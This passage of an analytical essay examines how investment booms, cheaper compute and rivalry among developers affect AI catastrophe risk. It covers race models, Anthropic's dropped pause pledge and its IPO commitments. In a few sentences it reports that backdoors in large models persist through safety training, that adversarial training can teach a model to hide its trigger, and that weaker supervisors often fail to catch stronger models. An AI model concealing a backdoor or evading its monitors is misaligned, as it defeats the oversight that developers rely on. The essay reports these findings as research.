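- 80 units if θ is 1, or 20 percent
- 160 units if θ is 1.5, or 33 percent.

So the share of compute that safety requires rises exactly when θ is above α/β, which is also when cheaper compute lowers safety. If θ changes as systems become more capable, this share peaks when θ drops back to α/β. Cheaper compute makes a race among identical developers more dangerous before the peak and safer after it.

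Jensen and colleagues treat θ as a constant, which rules out a peak, but θ could plausibly vary as systems become more capable. People can check the work of a weak system directly, so a slightly stronger one needs little extra care. Checking gets much harder around the point where systems surpass the people and software that supervise them. Later, systems that developers have good reason to trust might do most of the safety work.

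*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) offers some support for an uneven path. The paper treats supervision as a game between a weaker AI system and a stronger one, in which each side's skill depends on its general capability. Skill is flat while a system is too weak to play at all, rises through the middle range, and levels off once more capability no longer helps. If most dangers follow this pattern, the middle is the hardest stretch. But the supervisor's skill follows the same kind of curve, so what happens to the tax also depends on how far behind the supervisor is. I would not use this result to locate the peak. The argument for a climb is also stronger than the one for a descent, because a descent depends on AI systems that can do reliable safety work and on someone being able to tell that they can.

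The data do not locate the peak.

The timing matters because data centres outlast the models that first run on them. A developer that builds capacity while safety is cheap will still own the machines when safety becomes expensive, and will have a strong incentive to keep them running.

### What could measure θ and α

Performance has no natural unit, and a different scale for it would change θ and β but not their product θβ. The first result depends only on that product and α, so a developer could test the condition without measuring performance. It would train a model with four times the performance compute, give its safety team four times the compute as well, and check whether the odds of avoiding serious failures had gone up or down.

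The odds of a catastrophe are hard to measure because nobody can observe how often a model causes one, so researchers measure smaller failures. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which proposes a framework for measuring how safety problems change with scale, collects mixed results from earlier work. Attackers who fill a prompt with examples of bad behaviour need fewer examples to manipulate larger models. Backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, persist through safety training most in the largest models.

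Other problems shrink as models get larger. Among models trained on human feedback, with 2.7 to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the larger ones were harder to provoke into harmful answers. Larger models also need fewer examples to learn from adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it. But other researchers found no link between size and resistance to attack within families of models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

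These results probably reflect several values of θ, one for each danger. An average would then be misleading, because a developer that gets better at resisting manipulation every year can still lose control of a model through a backdoor. Size is also a poor measure of capability. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* notes that training a larger model is most efficient when the training data grows with the model, so two models of the same size can differ a lot in what they can do.

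The evidence on supervision is less mixed. Engels considers a chain in which a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which then supervises a still stronger one. In the main calculation, the gap between supervisor and supervised model is 400 points on the Elo scale. In chess, a player with that advantage would be expected to score about ten times as many points as the weaker player. Supervision then succeeds 51.7 percent of the time in a debating game, 13.5 percent in the deception game Mafia, 10 percent in finding a backdoor in computer code, and 9.4 percent in a war game. The rates fall further when the supervised system is stronger. That suggests a positive θ for supervision, at least while supervisors remain well behind. But games are very different from a developer's actual safeguards, and the figures don't establish whether θ is above α/β.

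A developer's report that its newest model is harder to monitor than the last one would be similar evidence that θ is above zero for monitoring. To tell whether cheaper compute had made things worse overall, outsiders would also need to know how much compute went into monitoring each model and how much that compute improved the monitoring.

Even less is known about α. Jensen and colleagues rely on research from 2021 and 2022 in which scores on some safety tests improved with scale in a regular way, and they note that helpful and harmless behaviour scaled similarly with model size. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) instead assumes strongly diminishing returns. In its scenario, moving all of a developer's compute into safety multiplies safety's share by 20 but the speed of learning by only 2.74. If the odds rose in line with the speed of learning, α would be about a third over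 that range. With β at one half, cheaper compute would then lower safety whenever θ exceeded about two thirds. These numbers illustrate one set of judgements and are not estimates.

Safety training can also improve a test score without improving safety. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites research that found adversarial training sometimes teaches a model to hide its backdoor trigger. A developer that counted failures before and after such training would measure a favorable α even though the model was still as dangerous as before.

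### Whether safety follows a power law

Both formulas are power laws, in which each doubling of compute multiplies the result by the same factor. This has some basis for performance, because a model's prediction error falls along a power law as size, data and compute grow, and some of these trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. Assuming that a developer's chance of winning a market follows the same law is a further step.

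Under this assumption, a developer with enough compute can always raise the odds of safety. With α at 0.5 and performance unchanged, going from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1 takes 121 times as much safety compute. But more compute may not help at all with a real safety problem until someone has the right idea. While researchers are stuck, α is effectively zero, and cheaper compute lowers safety for any positive θ. When someone finds a method that works, the odds could jump without any extra compute, which would appear in the formula as a rise in A.

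The result also depends on treating compute as the only input. Jensen and colleagues defend this simplification, partly because developers can respond to cheaper compute more easily than to cheaper researchers. But safety and performance may depend on people to different degrees. Suppose that doubling both compute and experienced staff would raise the odds of a safe outcome by 41 percent, while doubling compute alone would raise them by only 19 percent. If experienced staff are scarce, the relevant α is about 0.25 instead of 0.5. With β still at 0.5, the dividing line for θ drops from 1 to 0.5, and a technology with θ at 0.75 moves from the safe side to the dangerous side.

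The shortage of safety specialists makes this case realistic. Unlike with cheaper compute, a developer can also spend cheaper capital on salaries, which raises α again once newcomers have joined the field.

### The critical number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the effect of cheaper capital and compute on safety depends on market structure. It studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival.

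More resources per firm always bring forward the expected arrival of AGI. Their effect on conditional risk, the probability of disaster if someone builds AGI, depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical threshold. Below it, firms expect to gain from AGI, and more resources can make it safer because firms can pay for safety as well as capability, as UChicago Harris (2026) explains. Above it, firms expect to lose from AGI but race anyway, and more resources raise the conditional risk.

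A firm can have reason to race to build AGI even if it expects AGI to leave it worse off. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a disaster would cost every firm 200, and AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing one whoever builds it. The winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, while a firm that loses the race can expect −80. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if a rival is going to build it, each firm is 60 better off winning. The cost of the disaster doesn't affect that comparison because the firm bears it either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that this cost also cancels out in its own model of an AGI race.

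A hypothetical race to AGI shows how extra resources can help in one market and hurt in another. The prize is worth 1, and each firm loses 2 if there is a disaster. The risk of disaster is 25 percent times the square of the share of resources that the winner puts into speed, so it is 6.25 percent if that share is half. Firms discount later payoffs at 10 percent a year. With small budgets, a firm that put everything into speed would reach AGI in 50 years on average. With budgets ten times as large, it would take 5 years. Each firm chooses the split between speed and safety that is best for it, given the others' choices.

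| Firms | Conditional risk, small budgets | Conditional risk, tenfold budgets | Average wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6% | 8.9% | 38 years, then 4.2 years |
| 4 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 19 years, then 1.9 years |
| 8 | 11.8% | 12.6% | 9 years, then 11 months |

The critical number in this race is four. It is the point at which a firm that does not yet know who will win expects to gain nothing from AGI:

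(1 − δ) × V / n = δ × D

Here δ is the conditional risk, V is the prize, n is the number of firms, and D is the loss each firm would suffer in a disaster. The left side is a firm's expected share of the prize, and the right side is its expected loss. Adding firms reduces each firm's expected share but not its expected loss.

The sign change there has to do with how soon firms want AGI. Two firms that expect to gain from AGI want it soon, which pushes them towards speed. Larger budgets bring it close anyway, so they gain less by hurrying and can put more into safety. Eight firms that expect to lose from AGI would rather delay it, which makes them more cautious. When larger budgets bring it close anyway, caution delays it less, and the wish to beat the others matters more.

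Splitting a fixed sum among more firms is even worse for safety. If the two firms with large budgets were split into eight with the same total budget, the risk would rise from 8.9 to 12.2 percent and the average wait would fall from 4.2 to 3.6 years. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that fragmentation increases both total speed and conditional risk.

The invented race assumes that risk depends only on how a firm divides its resources, which corresponds to θ = α/β in the compute-price model. If θ were higher, large budgets would add danger even with two firms, and the improvement from 10.6 to 8.9 percent might disappear. Having few firms is therefore not enough to make extra money safe. The critical number would also be hard to apply to actual developers, because they would have to agree on how much they would lose in a catastrophe. That depends on whether an executive counts only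 the company's losses or also the deaths of everyone the executive knows.

According to UChicago Harris, the paper presents a case for limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, and for a cautious public developer.

### When firms can enter, stop or wait

Jensen and colleagues keep the set of developers fixed and say that their model would describe entry and exit poorly. This seriously limits its use for studying investment booms, because cheap capital lets new firms in. In the invented race with two firms, larger budgets lower the risk from 10.6 percent to 8.9 percent. If the same money also attracts six newcomers, the risk rises to 12.6 percent instead. The effect of investment on existing firms and its effect on the number of firms have to be added together, and they can have opposite signs.

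Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms may delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost. They may also deploy too early when the first to enter gains an advantage, and this becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. Cheaper compute could lead a waiting firm to enter or to keep waiting, because it lowers the cost of both entering now and catching up later.

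Firms can also choose to stop developing a technology. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each advance a technology until they decide to stop for good. Going further raises a firm's profits but adds to the risk of a disaster that wipes out both firms. If each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, the race ends no later than the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival stood still. A firm reaches that point when the percentage gain in profits from a little more development no longer exceeds the added risk. For example, it would continue if another month of work raised all later profits by 2 percent and carried a 1 percent risk of disaster, but it would stop if the risk were 3 percent.

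The model contains no price for compute, but its stopping rule suggests that an investment boom could lead firms to stop development later, at a more dangerous level of technology. This happens if the boom increases the percentage by which each further month of development raises profits. If it raises profits by the same proportion at every level of technology, firms stop at the same point as before.

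A single choice between speed and safety doesn't capture all the effects of time. In Gan's model, money that speeds up development means people spend fewer months with each dangerous model, but researchers also learn less before the next one. He counts the danger of training each stronger model separately because it exists at any speed. A firm with ample resources can devote a larger share of them to safety than a poor firm and still reach a stronger model before anyone knows enough to use its safety budget well.

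## How rivalry for a large prize sets the pace

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) showed how the value of being first can weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. In the paper's game, each developer decides once how much safety to trade for speed and cannot respond to what its rivals do afterwards.

An investment boom can intensify such a race by keeping more developers in it. Choi and colleagues note that the compute behind the most powerful models has grown about tenfold a year for a decade, so a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. But investors who cover a company's losses for years delay its exit.

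High valuations also suggest that investors expect a large prize for whoever comes first. The values of the leading private AI companies have historically doubled about every six months. Choi and colleagues give several reasons why an early lead might last: users' corrections improve the product, a better internal model speeds up work on the next one, and customers who have built their work around one system find it hard to switch. But the prize is only the part of a company's value that depends on winning. If a company would be worth $500 billion as the leader and $400 billion as a runner-up, the prize is $100 billion. If a boom doubled both figures, the prize would still be a fifth of the leader's value.

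### A race through a dangerous period

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) builds this distinction into a model of three identical developers. The model covers the same dangerous period as his work on dividing compute. Each developer picks a constant share of its compute for capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the developers choose.

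Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. It advances at a speed of

φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

Here x is the share of compute that goes to capability research, K is total compute, and φ(F) measures how much the current models help with the research. That help grows tenfold over the period. Because of the exponent, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed.

The hazard in each month is

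(h(F) + k(F) × speed) × e^(−S)

h(F) is the monthly danger of having a system of capability F in use. k(F) is the danger of each advance, which arises because nobody yet knows how a stronger model will behave. S is the stock of safety knowledge. At the usual 5 percent share, it grows by about 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

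A developer that puts half its compute into capability research finishes the period in 18 months. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. Three quarters of the danger falls in those last 3 months. Slowing down a little doesn't help much. If the developer halves its research share to 25 percent, it still finishes in only 22.1 months, because its compute keeps growing.

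Gan sums the monthly hazards into a cumulative hazard. At the racing pace, a month's delay lowers it by about 10.8 percentage points through extra knowledge and raises it by about 2.6 points through longer exposure. He calls the net reduction of 8.3 points the value of a month.

Delay adds risk when longer exposure to danger raises risk more than safety research lowers it. If that research produced no knowledge, every extra month would only prolong the danger, and even developers acting together would have no safety reason to slow down. Concentrating the same total danger in a shorter period also weakens the safety case for delay, but by less. If the period were 9 months instead of 18, each month of delay would add 6.4 points of risk through exposure, and knowledge would still remove about 11.

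### Why no developer waits

A developer that arrives a month late loses 0.25 percent of its payoff because later profits are worth less. It also loses ground to its rivals. In the main case, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize against any one rival by about 1.08, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals would have a 55 percent chance of winning, instead of 33 percent. The prize is half of what the three developers stand to gain, and they share the other half equally whoever wins. A developer that was level with its rivals and falls a month behind therefore loses another 2.5 percent of its expected payoff, for a total of 2.75 percent.

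In return, the developer reduces only the danger from its own systems, which is a third of the total. It therefore gains from delaying only if a month of delay is worth at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. If all three developers slowed down together, none would fall behind the others and the danger from all three would fall, so they would accept any month of delay worth more than 0.25 percent.

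Gan separates two reasons developers rush: they are competing for the prize, and each takes into account only part of the hazard it creates.

| | A month must be worth at least | Share of compute in capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both forces | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Partial hazard only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common pace | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

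The common pace is the single research share that would be best for the three developers jointly. It lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 69. The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, so this pace may not be the best one for society.

The contest's share of the gap between 75 and 6 percent depends on which of the two forces one removes first. Ending the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap. If developers already count the whole hazard they create, ending the contest only lowers the risk from 33 to 6 percent, closing 39 percent. The average is 65 percent. The order matters because the forces multiply. A developer that counts a third of the hazard gives every private reason to hurry three times as much weight. With a racing risk of 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first and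 20 percent if it is removed last, an average of 44 percent.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan assumed the prize's share of the total. None of these inputs is an estimate. He then set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose to put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, so the contest's large role is partly a result of that choice. In the model, the contest accounts for all the hurry that discounting and partial responsibility for the hazard don't explain. Some of that hurry could have another cause, such as the wish for revenue, which the model leaves out.

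The cause could also be disbelief in the danger. If the racing risk were 10 percent, a month's delay would be worth only 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent that developers would demand without any contest. They would then put more than half of their compute into capability research even if nobody gained by coming first. No positive strength of contest fits the assumed 50 percent share if the risk is below about 11.8 percent. Surveys of AI researchers have given median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although the risk should be higher in a full-speed race than in general. Executives who believe such estimates could be racing mainly for reasons other than the prize.

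The model also does not fit if the dangerous period would last less than about 13 months at full speed. With a 9-month period, a developer whose rivals put half their compute into capability research would do better by either almost stopping or going as fast as possible. If the contest instead keeps its original strength, all three developers put 95 percent of their compute into capability research and leave nothing for customers. No real company could do that for long, since customers help pay for the compute.

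The 69-month delay is just as hard to imagine, because developers would have to cut capability research to less than a thousandth of their compute. If a common pace could delay the end by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7 percent and the risk would be 47 percent, still much lower than 75 percent. But most of the benefit of moving together comes from delays much longer than anyone has agreed to.

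### More safety work in the same race

The earlier comparison between safety's share of compute and the need for safety work left out how competitors respond to a higher share. In this model, they speed up. If a rule made every developer put 25 percent of its compute into safety, the risk under racing would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share but a common pace, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

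Developers offset part of the extra safety by moving the remaining 75 percent of their compute into capability research. They do this because the more safety knowledge they have, the less danger another month of delay removes. Better safety research methods also lead developers to speed up. If each month of safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged pace, but only to 66 percent once developers had sped up.

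A fall of 21 points is still large, and close to what the common pace achieves with a one-year limit. A rule about safety spending may also be easier to enforce than one about speed if inspectors can see how a developer uses its compute. In these results, spending on safety reduces risk during a race but doesn't remove the reason to race. The same applies to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits and sets no limit on speed.

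A developer that slows down alone also reduces the risk. If one of the three adopts the common pace, the other two reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. That drop is about 27 percent of the reduction that all three would achieve together. But the developer that slowed down would gain by speeding up again, so the slowdown wouldn't last unless something bound the developer to it.

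Gan finds that open publication would remove both forces. If every developer immediately shared all its capability research, no one could get ahead, and each developer's work would add to a danger they all shared equally. They would slow to the common pace without a rule requiring it. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

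### Launching too early or waiting for others

In Gan's model, developers compete over how fast to build a system. Choi and colleagues ask when two firms that have already built their systems will launch them. Each firm can launch now or test privately and decide later. Launching an unsafe product causes harm, but the firm can then withdraw it. If only one firm launches early and its product is safe, that firm keeps more than half of the later market.

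Suppose that each product has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns the whole market 1 in each period, an unsafe one loses 1, and private tests reveal which products are safe before the second period. Launching now has an expected value of 0.45 − 0.55, or −0.1, and the firms would learn nothing from it that they wouldn't learn from the tests, so waiting would maximize their combined payoff.

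Now suppose a firm with a head start keeps 80 percent of the later market instead of half. If the products are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, the head start is worth 0.45 × 0.3, or 0.135. This exceeds the expected loss of 0.1, so each firm launches early whatever the other does.

If the products' risks are independent, both are safe only 20 percent of the time, and the head start is worth about 0.06, which isn't enough to make a firm launch alone. But if the rival launches, the firms split the market and the expected loss, and launching costs each only 0.05. So each firm launches if it expects the other to, although both would be better off waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out.

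The tests in the example are already perfect, so buying better ones would not stop the rush. A developer might spend heavily to learn whether its model is safe and still launch before the results arrive.

When tests are poor and the products are similar, one or both firms may instead hold back to learn from a rival's launch, even when launching together would earn them more. In the main numerical version, firms go from launching too early to launching too little as the chance that a product is unsafe rises. When that chance is above about 73 percent, neither firm launches early, whether they compete or cooperate.

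This result depends on being able to withdraw the product. A developer can switch off a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it may not be able to undo the theft of its model or a loss of control over it. The argument for letting a rival go first is also much weaker if the rival's failure would destroy both firms.

### Whether danger restrains the race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time and can see each other's progress. Their other work covers firms that stop for good. Safety advances at a steady rate of its own, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level safety has reached, but if it goes beyond that level, a disaster can end both firms' profits.

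In an invented example with two firms, each firm's progress at full speed raises its own profits by 2 percent a month and lowers its rival's by 1 percent. Safety advances at half that speed. Profits grow by 1 percent a month if both firms race, and by 0.5 percent, without any danger, if both keep pace with safety. Racing therefore pays better for both firms when the hazard is below 0.5 percent a month, or about 6 percent a year, and neither can trust the other to hold back.

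Above that level, both firms would prefer to keep to the safe pace. But if one firm races regardless, the other gives up 1 percentage point of profit growth each month by slowing to that pace. It is better off racing too, as long as the hazard is no more than 1 percent a month, or about 11 percent a year. Between that lower level and 1 percent a month, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1 percent a month, permanent racing is no longer stable, because even a short spell at the safe pace is worth the lost profit growth.

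The result is more hopeful than Gan's, but it depends on where the firms start. If their capabilities are already far ahead of safety research, waiting for it to catch up takes so long that they keep racing even when the hazard is high. A boom that pushes capability far beyond what safety researchers understand could therefore make later cooperation harder, even if everyone recognised the danger by then.

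Money can also help by speeding up safety work. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed instead of half, both levels in the example would halve, and the firms would hold back at lower levels of danger. Investment that increases the profit from each advance has the opposite effect. Cheaper capital makes later profits more valuable today, which tends to favour restraint if the hazard grows as firms get further ahead of safety.

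Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that develops a stronger model internally can build a lead before its rival finds out. In the example, with future profits discounted at 1.5 percent a month and a hazard of 0.55 percent, the threat of a renewed race deters cheating only if rivals learn of new models within about ten months. At a hazard of 0.75 percent, the threat works even if they take about five years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the delay.

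The more pessimistic model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where the harm from a disaster cancels out, assumes a rival that keeps accelerating, so waiting does not reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause by the leader lowers the danger until the follower catches up, and the follower may then hold back too. Their model seems to fit better when one company is clearly ahead, and the more pessimistic one when several are about to deploy equally dangerous systems.

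### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's change to its safety policy is one example of how a company acts when it expects rivals not to pause. The policy originally required the company to pause training of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that unconditional pledge. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

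Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was that the danger depends on what all frontier developers do, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. If Anthropic slowed down to add safeguards and others did not, it argued, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited the lack of effective regulation.

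The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken a promise, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments could be trusted. Many observers now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not to do anything that would much interfere with its business plans.

Anthropic's reasoning closely matches Gan's account of why a voluntary limit would not hold. But his numbers don't support the stronger claim that acting alone is pointless, since restraint by one of three developers still lowers the risk in his model from 75 to 57 percent. Anthropic could reply that the model treats developers as identical, whereas the company expects a less careful rival to take its place. The model can't settle this, because the answer depends on how much more dangerous the rival's systems would be and how much influence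 Anthropic would lose by falling behind.

It makes commercial sense for a developer to tie a pause to having a lead, but the lead may have to be long to change the incentives much. For a developer level with its rivals, a one-month delay lowers its expected payoff by 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize. By the same formula, the reduction is still about 2.1 percent for a developer a year ahead of both rivals, and 1.3 percent for one two years ahead. Such leads will be rare when investors fund several developers well enough to stay close together, so a promise to pause that depends on one will seldom apply.

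Anthropic's stated reasons are only weak evidence that rivalry caused the change. A company that wanted to protect its revenue could give the same reasons, and we can't tell from a public explanation which motive mattered more. Anthropic also still showed some restraint two months later, when it withheld Mythos from public release. But withholding a finished model is a smaller sacrifice than stopping work on the next one, because the company can still use the finished model internally and learn from it.

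In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support, though companies give up nothing by supporting a limit until they have to obey it. Companies that would accept a shared limit but refuse to slow down alone are behaving much like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of danger.

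### How much of the race would remain with less money

A fall in investment could affect the race by shrinking the prize, forcing developers out or slowing the growth of compute, and each can happen without the others. If lenders stop financing data centres, being first may be worth as much as before, but fewer companies can afford to try. If customers prove unwilling to pay for better models, the prize shrinks.

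The table shows how each change would affect the main case in Gan's model. The figures for compute growth come from holding compute constant in his formulas without changing how it is divided. In the other rows, the developers choose their research shares again.

| Change from the main case | Capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
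| Prize is a quarter of the total at stake instead of half | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two developers instead of three | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Compute stops growing | 50% | 32 months | 63% |
| Four or five developers instead of three | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Any of the three reductions would slow the race considerably but leave a substantial risk. A severe downturn might bring all three at once. The table also assumes that total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, extra developers don't necessarily make the others hurry more, but total risk still rises with their number in the cases Gan calculates. This agrees in direction with the result that larger budgets make AI more dangerous above a critical number of firms.

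More expensive capital has a small effect in the other direction. If the annual discount rate rose from 3 to 6 percent, the three developers would require a month of delay to be worth 9 percent instead of 8.3. They would care less about distant profits and disasters, so they would be slightly more inclined to hurry.

Some motives for the race don't depend on investors. In 2024, a US government commission on relations with China advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI have argued that democratic countries should develop such systems before authoritarian ones. People who want their country to win for military reasons would still want that after a stock market crash, and a government could pay for some of the work itself.

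Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think this rivalry makes a race unavoidable. Those who favour racing tend to treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what the other does. The two philosophers reply that racing also endangers the winner, for example through loss of control or a preventive war, and that it makes the other country more likely to race. If they are right, a government that took over from private investors would create part of the threat it was trying to counter.

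## How fixed commitments and investors press for early release

Like rivalry, debt and other fixed commitments can give a developer a reason to hurry. A fixed commitment is a payment that a firm has contracted to make whatever its revenue. A developer with a ten-year contract for computing capacity, for example, has to pay for it every month. Most of that money comes from customers, who prefer the newest models. People who think the boom makes AI more dangerous argue that such a developer can't afford to hold a model back for more testing.

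### From the contract to the customer

Developers sign long contracts because capacity at short notice is scarce and expensive. Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, its customers wanted more compute than it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of that purchase and a $2 billion charge for matching donations.

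Anthropic has committed to spend much more than its customers have committed to pay it. Businesses that pay by usage brought in about $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It tells investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects growth to slow. It has started offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts they can't cancel.

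Anthropic also acknowledges that the need for revenue can conflict with safety. It needs more capable models to attract customers, but stronger safeguards can delay those models and weaken its competitive position, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Enforcing its own rules also costs money. Between 5 and 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It keeps earning from them while it investigates. Some of these customers may have broken only commercial terms, without endangering anyone.

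Anthropic also can't use money it has promised to suppliers to pay safety specialists, though some of the compute that money buys can still go to safety research.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October but left the total of its commitments blank, so journalists added up the individual contracts and reached very different sums. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) carries Reuters' count from an earlier, confidential draft. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) summarises Fortune's count. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion and cautions that it mixes fixed payments with possible ones. According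 to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later.

| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Contracts with six cloud providers: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda | Kahn |
| $518 billion | Earlier amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, plus equipment leases from Broadcom and a deal with AMD | CNA |
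| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of compute agreements, plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 | UA.News |
| Up to $807 billion | Probably the six cloud contracts, Broadcom, AMD and future Google chips | IBTimes UK |
| $900.9 billion | All signed purchase commitments and leases, without AMD or the future Google chips | Observer |

This breakdown of the $807 billion is an inference. The six cloud contracts total $475.8 billion, the Broadcom leases $161.2 billion, the future Google chips at most $150 billion and the AMD deal about $20 billion, and these figures add up to exactly $807 billion. Anthropic leaves the Google chips and the AMD deal out of its own total because neither has a fixed dollar amount, so its full plans exceed $1 trillion.

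Most of this is hard to cancel. Mint's *Explained* reports that Anthropic must pay for any shortfall in the $110 billion of Amazon cloud services it has agreed to buy by April 2036, and can leave the contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it. The contracts with Google and Microsoft are similar, and Anthropic can cancel the Broadcom leases only if Broadcom defaults. These four suppliers accounted for $413.7 billion of the $518 billion in the September draft, which explains why Reuters said about 80 percent was firm.

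The share Anthropic can't easily get out of is slightly lower in the November total, at about $682 billion of $895.4 billion, or 76 percent. The other $213.8 billion or so depends on rights to terminate or on conditions such as financing, buildings and permits, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The largest contract Anthropic can cancel is probably the one with SpaceXAI, the AI unit of SpaceX, for up to $120.5 billion. From early 2027 either side can end it on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could also lose capacity it wants to keep.

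Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for compute in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The rest of the $900.9 billion is due between 2031 and 2045.

### What investors can do

For its November listing, Anthropic first planned to offer 825 million shares, including some from existing owners, at $70 to $78 each. Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026) reports that strong demand let it enlarge the offer to 980 million shares and charge more than planned. Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 on 18 November. Trading began the next day, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) calls the $81 billion sale the largest initial public offering on record. About $79 billion of that goes to the company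 before fees. Anthropic also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

Press reports value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Observer's count of shares outstanding implies a value closer to $1.1 trillion. The higher figure probably includes options and other shares that the company has yet to issue.

The new shareholders can't force a release by voting. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board, although thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule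 the trust.

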